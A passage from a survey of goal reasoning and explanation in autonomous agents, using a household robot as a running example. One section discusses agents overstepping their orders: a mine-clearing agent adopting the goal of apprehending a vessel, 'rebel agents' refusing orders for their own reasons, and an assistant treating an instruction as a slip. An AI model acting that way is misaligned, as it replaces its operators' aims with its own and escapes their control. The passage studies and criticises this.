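The robot first *formulates* the goal of getting the cup from the living-room floor to the kitchen before bedtime. It *selects* the goal once it has enough battery, *expands* it into possible plans, *commits* to one of them and *dispatches* that plan to its motors. If it then finds the jigsaw in the way, it can repair the plan by driving round it, go back and generate new plans, or defer the goal until the floor is clear. It can also reformulate the goal, for instance by deciding to put the cup on the side table instead. The robot drops the goal as completed if the person carries the cup out, or as failed if bedtime passes.

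A system called GRIM used this lifecycle to direct two simulated vehicles surveying an airport and office buildings after a disaster. It predicted how quickly the unsearched distance should shrink and reconsidered when progress fell below the worst case it had allowed for. According to Aha, GRIM completed more goals because it had strategies for repairing or revising them. He also argues that the lifecycle's explicit decision points make the agent's choices easier to inspect. The group's implementations simplified the theory by assuming that the agent had only one such goal in the lifecycle at a time.

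### Which surprises deserve a response?

A household robot that investigated every small surprise would never get the cup to the kitchen. Whether a surprise is a problem can depend on what the agent is trying to do. In *Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation*, Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues (2019) give the example of a roommate's loud music, which is a problem if you are studying for an exam but not if you are doing the laundry.

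Under their definition, a discrepancy $d$ is a problem if the agent observes $d$ without having expected it, if $d$ blocks at least one of the agent's goals, and if an explanation traces $d$ to a cause that the agent didn't intend. "Blocks" means that no plan can reach the goal without removing $d$. For example, an unexpectedly shut kitchen door is a problem if the robot can't deliver the cup without opening it. An unexpectedly shut bathroom door isn't a problem, because the robot can deliver the cup without opening that door.

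Kondrakunta and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated harbour. An underwater vehicle had to clear two areas of a shipping lane where it expected mines, and on the way it met other mines inside and outside the lane. After a delay, six ships set out through the lane. One agent ignored all the unexpected mines, an "eager" agent cleared every one it met, and a selective agent cleared only those in the lane. With no delay, few ships got through with any agent. With a delay of half a second or a second of simulated time, the selective agent got two more ships through than the eager one when mines were fairly dense. When there were few mines, the two did almost equally well.

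In a second simulation, the agent ran an institution whose employees sometimes objected to its policies. The eager agent negotiated over every objection and had run out of money by the 140th policy, after which its reputation fell. The selective agent lagged slightly between the 50th and 120th policies but still had money when the eager agent ran out.

Neither program applied the definition, however. Kondrakunta and colleagues gave the agents hand-written patterns for recognising problems. A mine had to lie in the shipping lane, and an objection had to have an intensity of at least 35. In the simulation, the penalty for ignoring an objection roughly doubles at that intensity. An agent whose developers have told it where the penalties jump should beat one that hasn't been told, so the results are stronger evidence that it helps to know which surprises matter than that an agent can work this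 out itself. Kondrakunta and colleagues also note that nobody has a general definition of a good set of goals to adopt in response to a problem.

### Choosing among the new goals

Some of the same researchers built GATAR, which has to choose among several responses to one surprise. GATAR runs on MIDCA, a cognitive architecture with one cycle for reasoning about the world and a second for monitoring the first. *Case-Based Explanations and Goal Specific Resource Estimations* (Gogineni, Kondrakunta et al., 2020) describes GATAR's stored explanation patterns, each of which links an unexpected observation to possible causes. For example, if GATAR finds a single mine in an area it expected to be clear, a fishing vessel may have laid the mine, the tide may have moved it there, or GATAR's sensor may be faulty. GATAR uses Bayesian inference to choose an explanation based on how probable each one is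 given the observations.

Each explanation suggests between one and three goals. For example, if the agent blames a fishing vessel, its goals are to apprehend the vessel, clear the mines and change the ships' route. GATAR discards any goal that would take more resources than it has left. It then keeps the goals with the highest priority and picks the one that needs the fewest resources. The home robot could use the same rule when it is in the hall with 15 minutes of battery left. Searching every room would take 40 minutes, so the robot would discard that goal. Looking behind the sofa would take four minutes and asking the person would take two, so if those two goals have equal priority, the robot would ask.

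Gogineni and colleagues compared GATAR with an agent that picked its new goals at random and an agent that never formed any. In each of ten scenarios, ten freight ships had to cross the mined route, starting between 0 and 200 seconds after the vehicle. When the vehicle had no head start, 17% of the ships got through under all three agents, because none of the agents had time to clear any mines. GATAR improved until the head start reached 150 seconds and did better than both other agents. The random agent got worse again at 200 seconds because it spent time chasing enemies instead of clearing mines. The agent that formed no new goals stopped improving at 100 seconds.

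These comparison agents were easy to beat. Every scenario put mines in transit areas that none of the agents had orders to clear, so an agent that only followed its orders would always leave ships in danger. The researchers also wrote GATAR's priorities and cost estimates by hand for this one domain. The experiment is decent evidence for the unsurprising claim that an agent with limited time should choose its new goals with some care.

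### An explanation the agent makes for itself

When GATAR concludes that a fishing vessel laid a mine, it produces what Kondrakunta and colleagues call an *internal* explanation, a hypothesis about what caused an unexpected event. The agent itself uses such explanations, to choose its next goal. An *external* explanation describes the agent's surprising behaviour to somebody else.

The home robot's internal explanation for the bare floor is "somebody moved the charger". If the person who moved it finds the robot searching behind the sofa and asks what it is doing, that explanation only tells them what they already know. They need to know that the robot is low on battery and is looking for the charger, and they may also want to know why it didn't ask them. The internal explanation includes neither the robot's need to charge nor its choice between searching and asking.

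Either kind of explanation can also be wrong when the other is right. Suppose the robot decides that the charger has been stolen and rolls to the front door to check the lock. Nobody stole it, so the internal explanation is false. But "I went to the door because I thought someone had stolen the charger" would be a faithful explanation of the trip, because that belief caused it.

### Could a good planner do all this?

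ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events) was the first agent to use goal-driven autonomy. It controlled a ship in a Navy training simulation with three scenarios. In one, it was identifying nearby ships when a submarine attacked. In another, it was delivering cargo when a storm began, and it had to find shelter and rescue people from a sinking ship. In the third, it hunted a submarine while sweeping the mines the submarine laid. Molineaux and colleagues report that ARTUE performed well and that each of its components contributed. *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations* (Klenk, Molineaux and Aha, 2012) extended the tests to a second simulation, a strategy game. There the agent had to gather resources, escort a harvester past hidden enemies and explore a map with blocked paths. It did better than an agent that planned only at the start and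 an agent that replanned but always for its original goal.

The tactical battle manager, a later agent from Aha's group that flew simulated fighter aircraft, is closer to an architecture with needs. It has a list of desires, such as staying safe and disrupting the enemy's movements, and scores from 0 to 1 how well the current situation satisfies each. A goal is a set of preferred scores. In 200 simulated battles of four aircraft against four, it won 127 and lost 50 against a version of itself with every main component simplified. Against RIPR, an agent designed with the help of former fighter pilots, it won 165 and lost 5. Aha attributes some of this to goal changes, and the full agent changed goals about five times as often as a version that could detect only incoming missiles. But the agent also recognised its opponents' behaviour and simulated the outcomes of its plans, and those abilities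 may account for much of its margin over RIPR.

Wheeler Ruml and his students at the University of New Hampshire think that this machinery is unnecessary. Paredes and Ruml (2017), in *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning*, argue that a sufficiently capable planner would already do what a goal reasoner does. McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, add that if ARTUE performs worse after a component is removed, this is only weak evidence that the component is needed, because a different design without it may still be better.

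Their alternative is *hindsight optimisation*. The agent generates several complete worlds, each consistent with its observations so far. For each action it could take now, it finds the lowest-cost way to continue in each world, then takes the action with the lowest average cost across those worlds. It has one permanent goal, to minimise cost, and any apparent change of goal results from new observations.

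McKenney and Ruml tested this on a 7-by-7 grid where a Navy ship protects four cargo ships from up to three hidden submarines. Penalties include 1 point for each move and 80 for each cargo ship lost. Over 200 random worlds, their planner had lower penalties than ships that patrolled a fixed route or rushed to whichever cargo ship was under attack. Only a planner that could see the submarines did better. The ship also started to patrol without being programmed to.

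That result is impressive for such a simple method, and it undermines the claim that an agent needs a separate goal reasoner to behave flexibly. But McKenney and Ruml didn't run ARTUE on their grid, so there is no direct comparison. Their planner also had unlimited time to plan and a reasonable model of how submarines move. They object that most of the reactive behaviour in goal-driven autonomy is hard-coded, but someone has to hard-code their planner's costs too. For the home robot, someone would have to decide in advance how many extra moves it should make to avoid disturbing a jigsaw.

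Hindsight optimisation also assigns no value to asking questions, which matters for a household robot. Suppose the charger is equally likely to be in any of ten places, and checking a place takes one minute. Asking the person takes one minute and driving to the right place takes another, so asking takes two minutes in total. In each imagined world, however, the planner is given the charger's location, so it plans to drive straight there if the first place is wrong. It therefore estimates that checking a place at random takes one minute with probability 0.1 and two minutes otherwise, an average of 1.9 minutes. That is less than the two minutes for asking, so the robot starts to search. The same comparison favours searching after every failure, and the search takes 5.5 minutes on average. Planners that account for what the robot will and won't know later can avoid this mistake, and McKenney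 and Ruml name one of them, POMCP, as an alternative.

Cardona-Rivera, Gardone and colleagues (2022), in *Re-examining the Planning Basis of Goal-driven Autonomy Problems*, blame part of the dispute on the field's failure to define its problem. They write that nobody can yet state precisely which features of a task call for a new goal rather than a new plan. Planners already generate subgoals whenever an action has an unmet precondition. Their example is an adventure game in which the player can see everything relevant and every action has a predictable result, yet quests keep changing what the player is trying to do. If they are right, hidden submarines and unexpected mines are not essential to goal reasoning, even though nearly all the experiments are about them.

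### Treating an instruction as evidence

Asking is even more important when the robot doesn't know what the person wants, because it can find a charger by looking but can't sense a person's wishes. Its one piece of evidence about them is the instruction it received.

*Inverse reward design*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes use of this. Designers usually write a reward function with particular situations in mind. The agent should therefore read the stated reward as evidence about the true one, and it should trust that evidence mainly in situations like those the designer was thinking of. In Bayesian terms:

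$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{stated}) \propto P(\text{stated} \mid \text{true}) \times P(\text{true})$$

The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the environment they are designing for. The probability that a designer chooses a particular reward is proportional to $e^{\beta V}$, where $V$ is how well the resulting behaviour scores on the true reward in that environment, and $\beta$ measures how reliably designers choose well. This $\beta$ is unrelated to Cox's function.

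Suppose the person wants either everything off the floor or everything except unfinished projects off the floor, and the robot considers both equally likely. The person could have given either instruction, and chose "everything off the floor". If there was no unfinished jigsaw in the room on the first day, both instructions would have led to the same behaviour, so the person's choice is not evidence of which they want. The probability that they want jigsaws cleared away stays at 50%. If there was an unfinished jigsaw on the floor, and giving the right instruction was worth 2 points more than giving the wrong one, then with $\beta = 1$ the probability rises to $e^2/(e^2 + 1)$, or 88%.

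Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a simulated world where the designer had set rewards for terrain such as grass and dirt but hadn't considered lava, which the robot later met. A robot that followed the stated rewards literally often drove through the lava. A robot that used inverse reward design and planned to guard against the worse possibilities was better at avoiding it. However, this caution will sometimes make a robot avoid harmless or useful things that its designer didn't mention.

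### Learning what the person wants while helping

An assistant can learn what a person wants from their actions as well as their instructions. In an *assistance game*, a person and an assistant act in the same world and share one reward function. Only the person knows this function, so the assistant has to infer it from what the person does. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces the idea to Fern and colleagues and defines the game as a Markov game, in which the players' actions determine how the world changes from one state to the next. The reward's parameters are drawn from a known probability distribution at the start of the game.

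The robot can learn about the person's wishes without interrupting anyone. Suppose it sees the person cross the room and step carefully round the jigsaw, and that people do this 90% of the time if they want the jigsaw left alone and 20% of the time if they want it cleared away. Starting from 50%, the probability that the person wants it cleared away falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.45), or about 18%.

This takes one line of arithmetic when there are two possible wishes, but people can want an enormous number of things. *AssistanceZero* scales the approach up to a building game based on Minecraft, with about $10^{400}$ possible goals. The assistant extends AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines a neural network with search. The assistant's network also predicts the person's next actions and the reward, so it can plan while still unsure what the person is building. It did better than assistants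 trained with standard reinforcement learning or by imitation, and human players needed fewer actions to finish a building with its help.

This went well beyond the small problems in earlier research. But the goals in the game are block structures, and a player reveals a lot about a house by building its first wall. A person may show no sign of a wish such as "don't talk to me while I'm on the phone" until the robot violates it. The assistant also has to start with a probability distribution over possible wishes. If the real wish isn't in it, watching the person for longer may just make the robot more confident in a wrong one.

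### When asking beats acting

The robot in front of the jigsaw can put it away, leave it, or ask. Let $p$ be the probability that the person wants it put away. Let $b$ be the benefit of doing so if they do, $h$ the harm if they don't, and $c$ the cost of interrupting them with a question. If the person always gives a correct answer, the expected values are:

- put it away: $pb - (1-p)h$
- leave it: $0$
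- ask: $pb - c$

Asking is best when $c/b < p < 1 - c/h$. If the benefit $b$ is 2, the harm $h$ is 20 (an afternoon's work) and the cost $c$ is 0.5, the robot should ask whenever $p$ is between 25% and 97.5%.

| Probability that the person wants it put away | Put it away | Leave it | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% (after seeing them step round it) | −16.0 | 0 | −0.1 | Leave it |
| 50% | −9.0 | 0 | 0.5 | Ask |
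| 99% | 1.8 | 0 | 1.5 | Put it away |

By contrast, taking a cup that the person hasn't finished with does a harm of perhaps 1, so the robot should ask only if $p$ is between 25% and 50%, and above that it should just take the cup. If the person is on the phone and an interruption does a harm of 3, asking is never worth it. The robot should leave the jigsaw alone and ask when the call is over.

The robot's own needs complicate this. Asking a question also gives the robot some company, which it might value at 0.6 if its need for contact is unmet. Asking would then have a net benefit of 0.1, so the robot would ask about every cup in the house. The person might at first mistake this for conscientiousness.

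The calculation also assumes that the robot has noticed there is something to ask about. The rule that everything on the floor except furniture is out of place effectively sets $p$ to 1, so the robot never considers asking.

Agents built on large language models have this problem too. Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2025) studied it by removing important details from reports of real software bugs. They compared agents given the full report, agents given only the shortened one, and agents that could question a simulated user who knew the missing details. Talking to the user improved results considerably. But the models were poor at telling complete reports from incomplete ones, so on their own they often failed to ask when they should have. Those models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may be better at this. Still, using answers well and knowing when to ask are separate abilities,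 so training a model to do the first won't necessarily teach it the second.

### How far should an agent change its own goals?

GATAR's orders were to clear mines from two areas. If it decides that a fishing vessel laid a stray mine, it may adopt the goal of apprehending the vessel. Gogineni and colleagues reason that removing the cause of a problem stops it from happening again. But the tide could equally have moved the mine, or a faulty sensor could have misreported it. Outside a simulation, an agent like this would sometimes pursue an innocent crew, even though the operator agreed only to mine clearance.

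Aha calls goal reasoning "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained" and wants guarantees that an agent's new goals will be consistent with what its operator intended. He admits that such guarantees are hard to give when nobody can predict every situation, and harder if the agent keeps learning. Most existing agents don't depart from their orders while the operator is available. But Aha sees a need for "rebel agents", which can object to an order or refuse it. An agent might rebel because it knows something the operator doesn't, because somebody is in danger, or because it prioritizes another objective for reasons of social justice.

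These reasons for rebelling are very different. If the person sends the home robot to recharge in the hall and it refuses because the charger is no longer there, it is still pursuing the person's aim. If it refuses to tidy because it has concluded that people should do their own housework, it has replaced the person's aim with its own. McKenney and Ruml's planner has a single fixed goal, minimising cost, so it could never do the second. It also cannot question a cost that its designer got wrong. An agent in an assistance game treats the person's aim as fixed and revises only its estimate of that aim. It can still disobey, though. If it is confident enough that the person wants the jigsaw left alone, it may treat "put that away" as a slip of the tongue.

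The calculation for deciding when to ask partly solves this problem, because adopting a new goal is also an action with a possible benefit and a possible harm. If the robot is wrong to look behind the sofa, it loses a few minutes, so it needn't ask first. Detaining an innocent crew would do so much harm that an agent should ask even when it is almost certain that the crew is guilty. The underwater vehicle may have nobody to ask for weeks, so its designers have to decide before launch which goals it may adopt alone. They can approve a retreat to a safe point much more easily than an arrest.

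## Why are the decisions of such architectures hard to explain?

The home robot drives up to the armchair and asks the person sitting there to plug it in. The person does, then wonders why the robot didn't just drive to its charger. The three-goal calculation gives every number behind that decision, but a short, true explanation is still hard to find. Mikeda and Goertzel describe CLARION's view of motivation as "context-sensitive, combinatorial, dynamic, and gradual". Those properties are sensible for needs, but they cause much of the difficulty in explaining the robot's decisions.

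### Two needs, one action

The obvious answer is "because my battery was low". We can test this by setting the energy drive to zero, leaving everything else unchanged, and recomputing the probabilities. We can then do the same with the drive for contact.

| | Recharge | Approach the user | Ask the user to plug me in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both drives active | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Energy drive at zero | 0.004 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
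| Contact drive at zero | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

Removing either drive changes the most probable goal. With a low battery but no need for company, the robot would probably have driven to the charger. Either "My battery was low" or "I wanted company" alone therefore misstates the cause.

Naming both needs is better, but it still leaves out how they combined. Asking was stronger than recharging because it gained 0.324 from the drive for contact and lost only 0.16 from the drive for energy. It was stronger than approaching the user for a chat because it gained 0.24 from the drive for energy, slightly more than the 0.216 it lost from the drive for contact. The amounts matter too, since with the battery at 28% instead of 20%, asking would only have tied with approaching. This example has two drives, while CLARION's full list has sixteen, any of which can add to the strength of any goal.

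### The part played by chance

If the robot chose again that evening with the same drives, it would choose a different goal about half the time. The drives explain why asking was the most probable goal, but not why the robot asked this time instead of coming over for a chat, which was nearly as likely.

In the equations that Gomez and Sun use, four more random draws come between the goal and the action. Even the readable rules in the upper level are drawn at random from those that match, with probabilities that depend partly on how often each rule has worked before, according to *The Action-Centered Subsystem*, a set of lecture slides by Wilson, Helie and Sun. Suppose the robot had a 50% chance of choosing this goal, a 62% chance of following its rules and two equally useful rules to pick from. The combination of choices it made then had a probability of about 16%.

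A designer can reduce the role of chance by lowering the temperature. But the robot would then rarely pursue anything except its strongest goal, so it would have fewer opportunities to discover that something else works better.

### Learned parts contain no reasons

The drive for contact was strong partly because its stimulus level was 0.9. Suppose that number came from a neural network, which judged from a camera image that the person was free to talk. The person might ask what that judgement was based on, but nothing in the network's weights corresponds to a reason such as "the book is closed".

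CLARION has networks like this throughout its lower level. Wilson and colleagues write that the units in these networks can accomplish tasks but are "generally not individually meaningful". Sun (2025), in *Enhancing Computational Cognitive Architectures with LLMs*, likens this level to the implicit mind, a black box that can produce thoughts without identifiable intermediate steps. He proposes putting large language models there, which would give CLARION far more knowledge but wouldn't make the lower level easier to interpret.

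CLARION has a partial remedy. When an action chosen by the network succeeds, a learning algorithm can write a rule that links the situation to the action, and Sun suggests using these rules for explanations. However, such a rule may describe the network's behaviour without describing how the network produced it. In an example from the slides, a network learns to predict where a mark will appear next. The first extracted rule is "after 1 2 3 2 3 comes 4". The algorithm may later simplify the rule so that the first and third positions no longer matter, although the network may still be using them. Similarly, "beep when the battery is low and somebody is nearby" could accurately summarize when the robot beeps but poorly explain what made it beep.

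Pat Langley would not accept the lower level as a source of explanations. In *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, Langley (2019) argues that an agent must give genuine insight into why it acted, rather than a plausible story made up afterwards. He therefore wants agents whose decision-making is transparent from the start, which rules out opaque policies learned from large training sets.

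Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, take a less strict approach, leaving the main decisions to a BDI agent and restricting neural networks to narrow jobs such as classifying images. Their example is a rover that inspects a nuclear waste store. If asked why it changed course, the rover could answer that its sensors had found an obstacle and show the operator the image, so that the operator can see whether the obstacle is a drum or a shadow. This is a good idea for the home robot too, though it lets people catch the network's mistakes without explaining why the network makes them.

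### Needs change before anyone asks

An action driven by a need should weaken that need. If the action works, it removes its own cause.

Suppose the person waits an hour before asking why the robot came over. The battery is now at 80%, so the energy drive has fallen from 0.40 to 0.10, while the drive for contact has fallen only slightly, from 0.54 to 0.45. If the robot recomputes its choice from these numbers, "approach the user" gets a probability of 0.75 and "ask the user to plug me in" only 0.23. It would then wrongly conclude that it came over mainly for company, because it would be explaining the choice it would make now instead of the one it made an hour ago.

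The agent may also have changed since it made the decision. In Sun's version of CLARION, the reward for reaching a goal adjusts the networks in the lower level. When the learning algorithm in Wilson and colleagues' slides generalises a rule, it deletes the old version, so the rule that sent the robot to the armchair on Monday may no longer exist on Wednesday. To explain that decision correctly, the robot needs a decision trace that it stored on Monday.

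### What nobody specified

"Why did you put my jigsaw away?" is harder to answer. "To keep the living room tidy" is true, but the person gave the robot that goal and already knows it. The room could also have been tidy with the jigsaw left where it was. The robot moved it because of a developer's rule that everything on the floor except furniture is out of place, and none of the robot's goals or needs explains that rule.

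Some defaults have no reason behind them. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, advised doctors on infections by applying several hundred if-then rules. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey found that it often considered one hypothesis before another only because of the order in which people had entered the rules. A doctor who watched MYCIN ask about alcoholism before steroids might look for a medical reason, but there might not be one.

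An agent can instead fill the gap with a guess. Sun imagines a CLARION agent in an unfamiliar house that is asked, "could you bring me a knife?" It has no explicit knowledge of where the knives are, so it prompts its language model, which suggests trying the kitchen. The goal of bringing a knife explains why the agent is searching, but not why it started in the kitchen. Anyone can supply that reason here, but this would be much harder if the agent had guessed that the person doesn't mind interruptions during phone calls, especially if it had stored the guess in the same form as a fact.

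### Goals show the end point, numbers show the trade-off

How much an agent can explain also depends on how it represents what it is trying to do. Langley compares symbolic goals with numeric evaluation functions. A goal, often a logical expression, describes a condition to bring about. An evaluation function scores situations by adding up weighted features, as many game-playing programs do. Goals give chains of actions an explicit end point, while evaluation functions show how a plan handles trade-offs.

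If the home robot had only goals, it could explain its whole route by saying that it drove round the table to reach the armchair, and went to the armchair to get plugged in. But it couldn't explain why it preferred this to driving to the charger. If it used only a function, it could report that asking scored 0.564 and recharging 0.40, and how much each drive contributed to those scores. But the scores don't show what would count as finishing the task, or how driving round the table helped.

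Langley therefore favours a hybrid that attaches a function to each goal and uses the weighted sum of these functions to guide planning. A robot built this way could answer: "I came over to get plugged in. The charger would have been better for my battery, but this way I also had some company." This answer includes both a goal and a trade-off, and is short enough to say aloud.

Langley's talk *Integrating Plan Generation, Execution, and Monitoring for Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* presents PUG, an architecture that attaches utilities to symbolic goals and evaluates plans by mental simulation. The talk demonstrates PUG on physical tasks with competing objectives and unexpected events, but explanation was still a planned extension. The case for combining symbolic goals with utilities therefore rests on what the two representations contain, since Langley doesn't test whether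 people get better explanations from the combination.

CLARION already combines explicit goals with numeric strengths, but explanations of its decisions would still raise the question of where the numbers came from, for example why asking to be plugged in has a relevance of 0.6 to company. *TREX* (2026), on reinforcement learning with several objectives, describes agents that receive the user's priorities as a list of weights, such as 0.75 and 0.25. An explanation then has to cover both those priorities and the trade-offs the agent has learned, and research on this is scarce. The home robot's decisions are even harder to explain, because its owner never gave it any weights.

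BDI agents avoid the numbers only because the BDI model, as Mikeda and Goertzel point out, doesn't account for where desires come from or how their strength changes. A BDI robot can report that it wanted to recharge, but it can't explain why it wanted to.

### Are symbolic architectures transparent by construction?

People who build symbolic agents often call their designs transparent. The review *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) classifies BDI agents as "transparent". *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021) says they are easy to log and have "some self-explanatory concepts", such as beliefs. Luckcuck and colleagues say more cautiously that the techniques behind them are "(relatively) easy to inspect".

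This is largely true for developers. They can trace an action back through the events that led to it. For agents written in the BDI language GWENDOLEN, they can also use a model checker, a program that examines every possible run of the agent. It can prove, for instance, that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its destination. Luckcuck and colleagues also propose a "dry run", in which an inspector asks why the rover can't go to a certain place. The agent reasons through the instruction without moving, and the explanation gives the condition that blocked it.

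Users get much less from inspection. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter on MYCIN, the program's explanations grew out of a debugging command that displayed the current rule as LISP code, which the team then translated into English so that doctors could read it. Clancey found that readable rules weren't enough when he built a tutoring program for medical students on top of MYCIN. One rule was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Every student could read it, but MYCIN didn't contain the reason, which is that the drug builds up in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The doctors often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct either.

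Size is another problem. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), the full explanation of why a toy coffee-fetching agent got its own card first already contains six factors. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) argues that rule-based systems are not intrinsically interpretable, and that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. It also distinguishes the size of a whole model from the work of following one decision through it. A developer might easily follow the dozen rules that produced one decision and still not know what the other two thousand will do later.

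Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, assessed a service robot that shows the gap between developers and users. Its planner logs what it did and why, so the information is reliable, but developers have to turn the log into answers by hand. A search-and-rescue system built on BDI concepts answered questions automatically because its developers had added software to do this. In a third system, which schedules taxis, the planner keeps similarly reliable information, but the deep-learning module provides no explanation. Only Winikoff and colleagues have used the scoresheet so far, but the differences between these systems are clear.

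Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, looked back on MYCIN and concluded that being a "glass box" is a relation between a design and the practices of a community, not a property of a representation. This seems right, since the developer who wrote the home robot's rules can understand them even if the person in the armchair cannot.

### Changing the cause and running the agent again

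Readable internals also make explanations easier to check, though reading the log isn't enough. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that someone reading a finished record can't tell a cause from something that merely happened alongside it. They discuss failures of language-model agents, but a low battery in the home robot's log could likewise be either a cause of its decision or a coincidence. They propose freezing the agent partway through, changing only the factor that the explanation names, and letting the agent continue.

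Setting a drive to zero is a test of this kind, but one rerun proves little if the agent chooses partly at random. The home robot still asks to be plugged in one time in ten when its energy drive is set to zero. A tester can run it many times with and without the drive and compare how often it asks. Twenty runs of each would usually be enough to reveal a fall from 50% to 10%.

The other option is to reuse the original random number. Suppose the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and goes through the goals in the order of the table above, adding up their probabilities until the total passes that number. A draw of 0.7 selects "ask the user to plug me in". With the same draw and no energy drive it selects "approach the user", and with no contact drive it selects "recharge". This shows what would have happened on that particular evening, whereas repeated runs show a tendency. (The answer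 for a single evening can depend on the order in which the program lists the goals, which has nothing to do with needs.)

Reusing the random number requires restoring the agent exactly, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that this is easy to get wrong. They saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random and a fixed program chose the actions. They then restored each state and compared what followed with the original run. The two differed in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states matched, but they didn't include the current position in the stream of random numbers. Every difference disappeared once the researchers saved that position too. Even before the fix, five restored copies had agreed with one another in all 24 states, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed the error. For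 a robot that learns, the saved state must also include the networks and rules as they were at the time.

The tester also has to choose what to change. Setting the energy drive to zero leaves the battery at 20%, so any rule that reads the battery level directly will still fire. Charging the battery tests the drive and those rules together. *Project Ariadne* (2026) changes a single step in a language-model agent's written reasoning and has the agent regenerate the later steps, so some of the resulting difference may be due to chance.

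Winikoff and colleagues suggest testing an explanation by looking for two situations in which the agent behaves differently even though everything the explanation mentions is the same. Suppose the robot says it asked for help because its battery was at 20% and the person had put down their book. If both are true on other evenings but the robot nearly always drives to the charger instead, the explanation has left something out, perhaps how much company the robot had already had that day.

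Rerunning the agent can also expose a default. If the developer exempts unfinished jigsaws from the rule about things on the floor, the robot leaves the jigsaw alone, even though its goal is still a tidy living room. This shows that the rule caused its earlier behavior. But somebody has to suspect the rule before testing it, and an explanation that mentions only goals and needs gives them no reason to.

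## What must an agent record, and how does it compute an answer to "why"?

To answer the person in the armchair without help, the home robot needs a decision trace and a procedure that turns the trace into a short reply. Researchers have built such procedures since the 1970s, and the early ones show what goes wrong when the trace is incomplete.

### Replaying rules and rerunning decisions

Early expert systems such as MYCIN answered "why" by replaying the rules that led to a conclusion. For an agent that acts over time, the replay becomes very long. TacAir-Soar, a simulated fighter pilot built in Soar, fired more than 6,000 rules in a typical run, and many of them dealt with programming details that would mean nothing to a real pilot.

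*Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, an addition to TacAir-Soar that answered questions after a mission without a full list of rule firings. Whenever the simulated pilot began an action that a developer had marked as explainable, Debrief stored the action and everything relevant in working memory that had changed since the last stored event. To answer a question, Debrief rebuilt the situation and ran the pilot's own decision-making in it, with the sensors and controls disconnected. It first checked that the pilot would make the same choice. Then it deleted facts one at a time and reran the choice. If the pilot chose something else, the deleted fact was one of the reasons.

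When a user asked why the pilot had started using its weapons, Debrief needed seven of these reruns. Two showed that the enemy aircraft mattered, and five identified which facts about it mattered, such as that it was known to be hostile and that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Debrief also reported that the pilot might have flown closer in slightly different circumstances. The user could then ask why the pilot believed that the rules allowed an attack, and Debrief looked for the reasons in much the same way. Johnson added questions about beliefs because Navy Reserve pilots who tried the system often wanted to ask them.

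This is an early version of changing the cause and running the agent again, and it can miss two kinds of reasons. Debrief could miss a reason that was the absence of something, because Soar's learning mechanism cannot always trace such conditions. If the home robot started talking because there was no phone call, Debrief might not identify that reason unless the developer had stored "phone call: none" as an explicit value. Deleting facts one at a time also misses reasons when each is sufficient on its own. Suppose the robot goes to its charger if its battery is low or if it is after ten o'clock, and one evening both are true. Deleting either fact alone changes nothing, so neither would count as a reason.

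### Agents that could report but not explain

Ten years later, van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, added explanations to Full Spectrum Command, a training game in which a US Army captain commands about 120 simulated soldiers. Core, Lane and colleagues (2006), in *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, credit them with coining the term "explainable artificial intelligence". The game logged thousands of events in each mission, including every shot and every new task. Afterwards the player could click on a soldier and choose one of five questions about the platoon: what its mission was, how far the mission had progressed, how it was organised, how many soldiers it had, and how much ammunition was left.

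None of these is a "why" question, and the system could not have answered one in any depth. A platoon clearing a building secured the perimeter before going in because its task knowledge listed the steps in that order. The task knowledge did not include the reason for the order. Core and colleagues describe the same gap in a fire team that throws a grenade into a room before entering. If the programmer wrote the throw only as the step before entering, the program contains nothing that could explain it.

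A developer can write the missing reasons into a separate file, but someone must then update it whenever the soldiers' behaviour changes, or the explanations become false. It is safer to import goals, preconditions and effects directly from the program that controls the behaviour, if the program has them. When Core and colleagues did this for a simulated doctor, they found some bugs in the doctor's model of actions. Van Lent's team similarly found that explanations of how the smaller squads behaved revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. The team removed these explanations partly for that reason, but it seems like a good reason to keep them, at least for developers.

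McGuinness, Glass and colleagues (2007), in *Explaining Task Processing in Cognitive Assistants That Learn*, did better with ICEE, an explanation system for a BDI office assistant. Their example is buying a laptop, which means getting three quotes, getting a form signed and sending the order to the purchasing department. If the user asks why the assistant is doing one of these tasks, ICEE builds a justification with three parts:

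- Relevance: the task serves a goal that the user already accepts.
- Applicability: the conditions for starting the task were met.
- Termination: at least one condition for ending the task has not been met.

Asked why it is searching behind the sofa, the home robot could answer that finding the charger would let it recharge, that the charger wasn't in the hall, and that it hasn't found the charger yet. The last part is useful because people often want to know why something is still going on. Explanations of logical inference generally have no equivalent.

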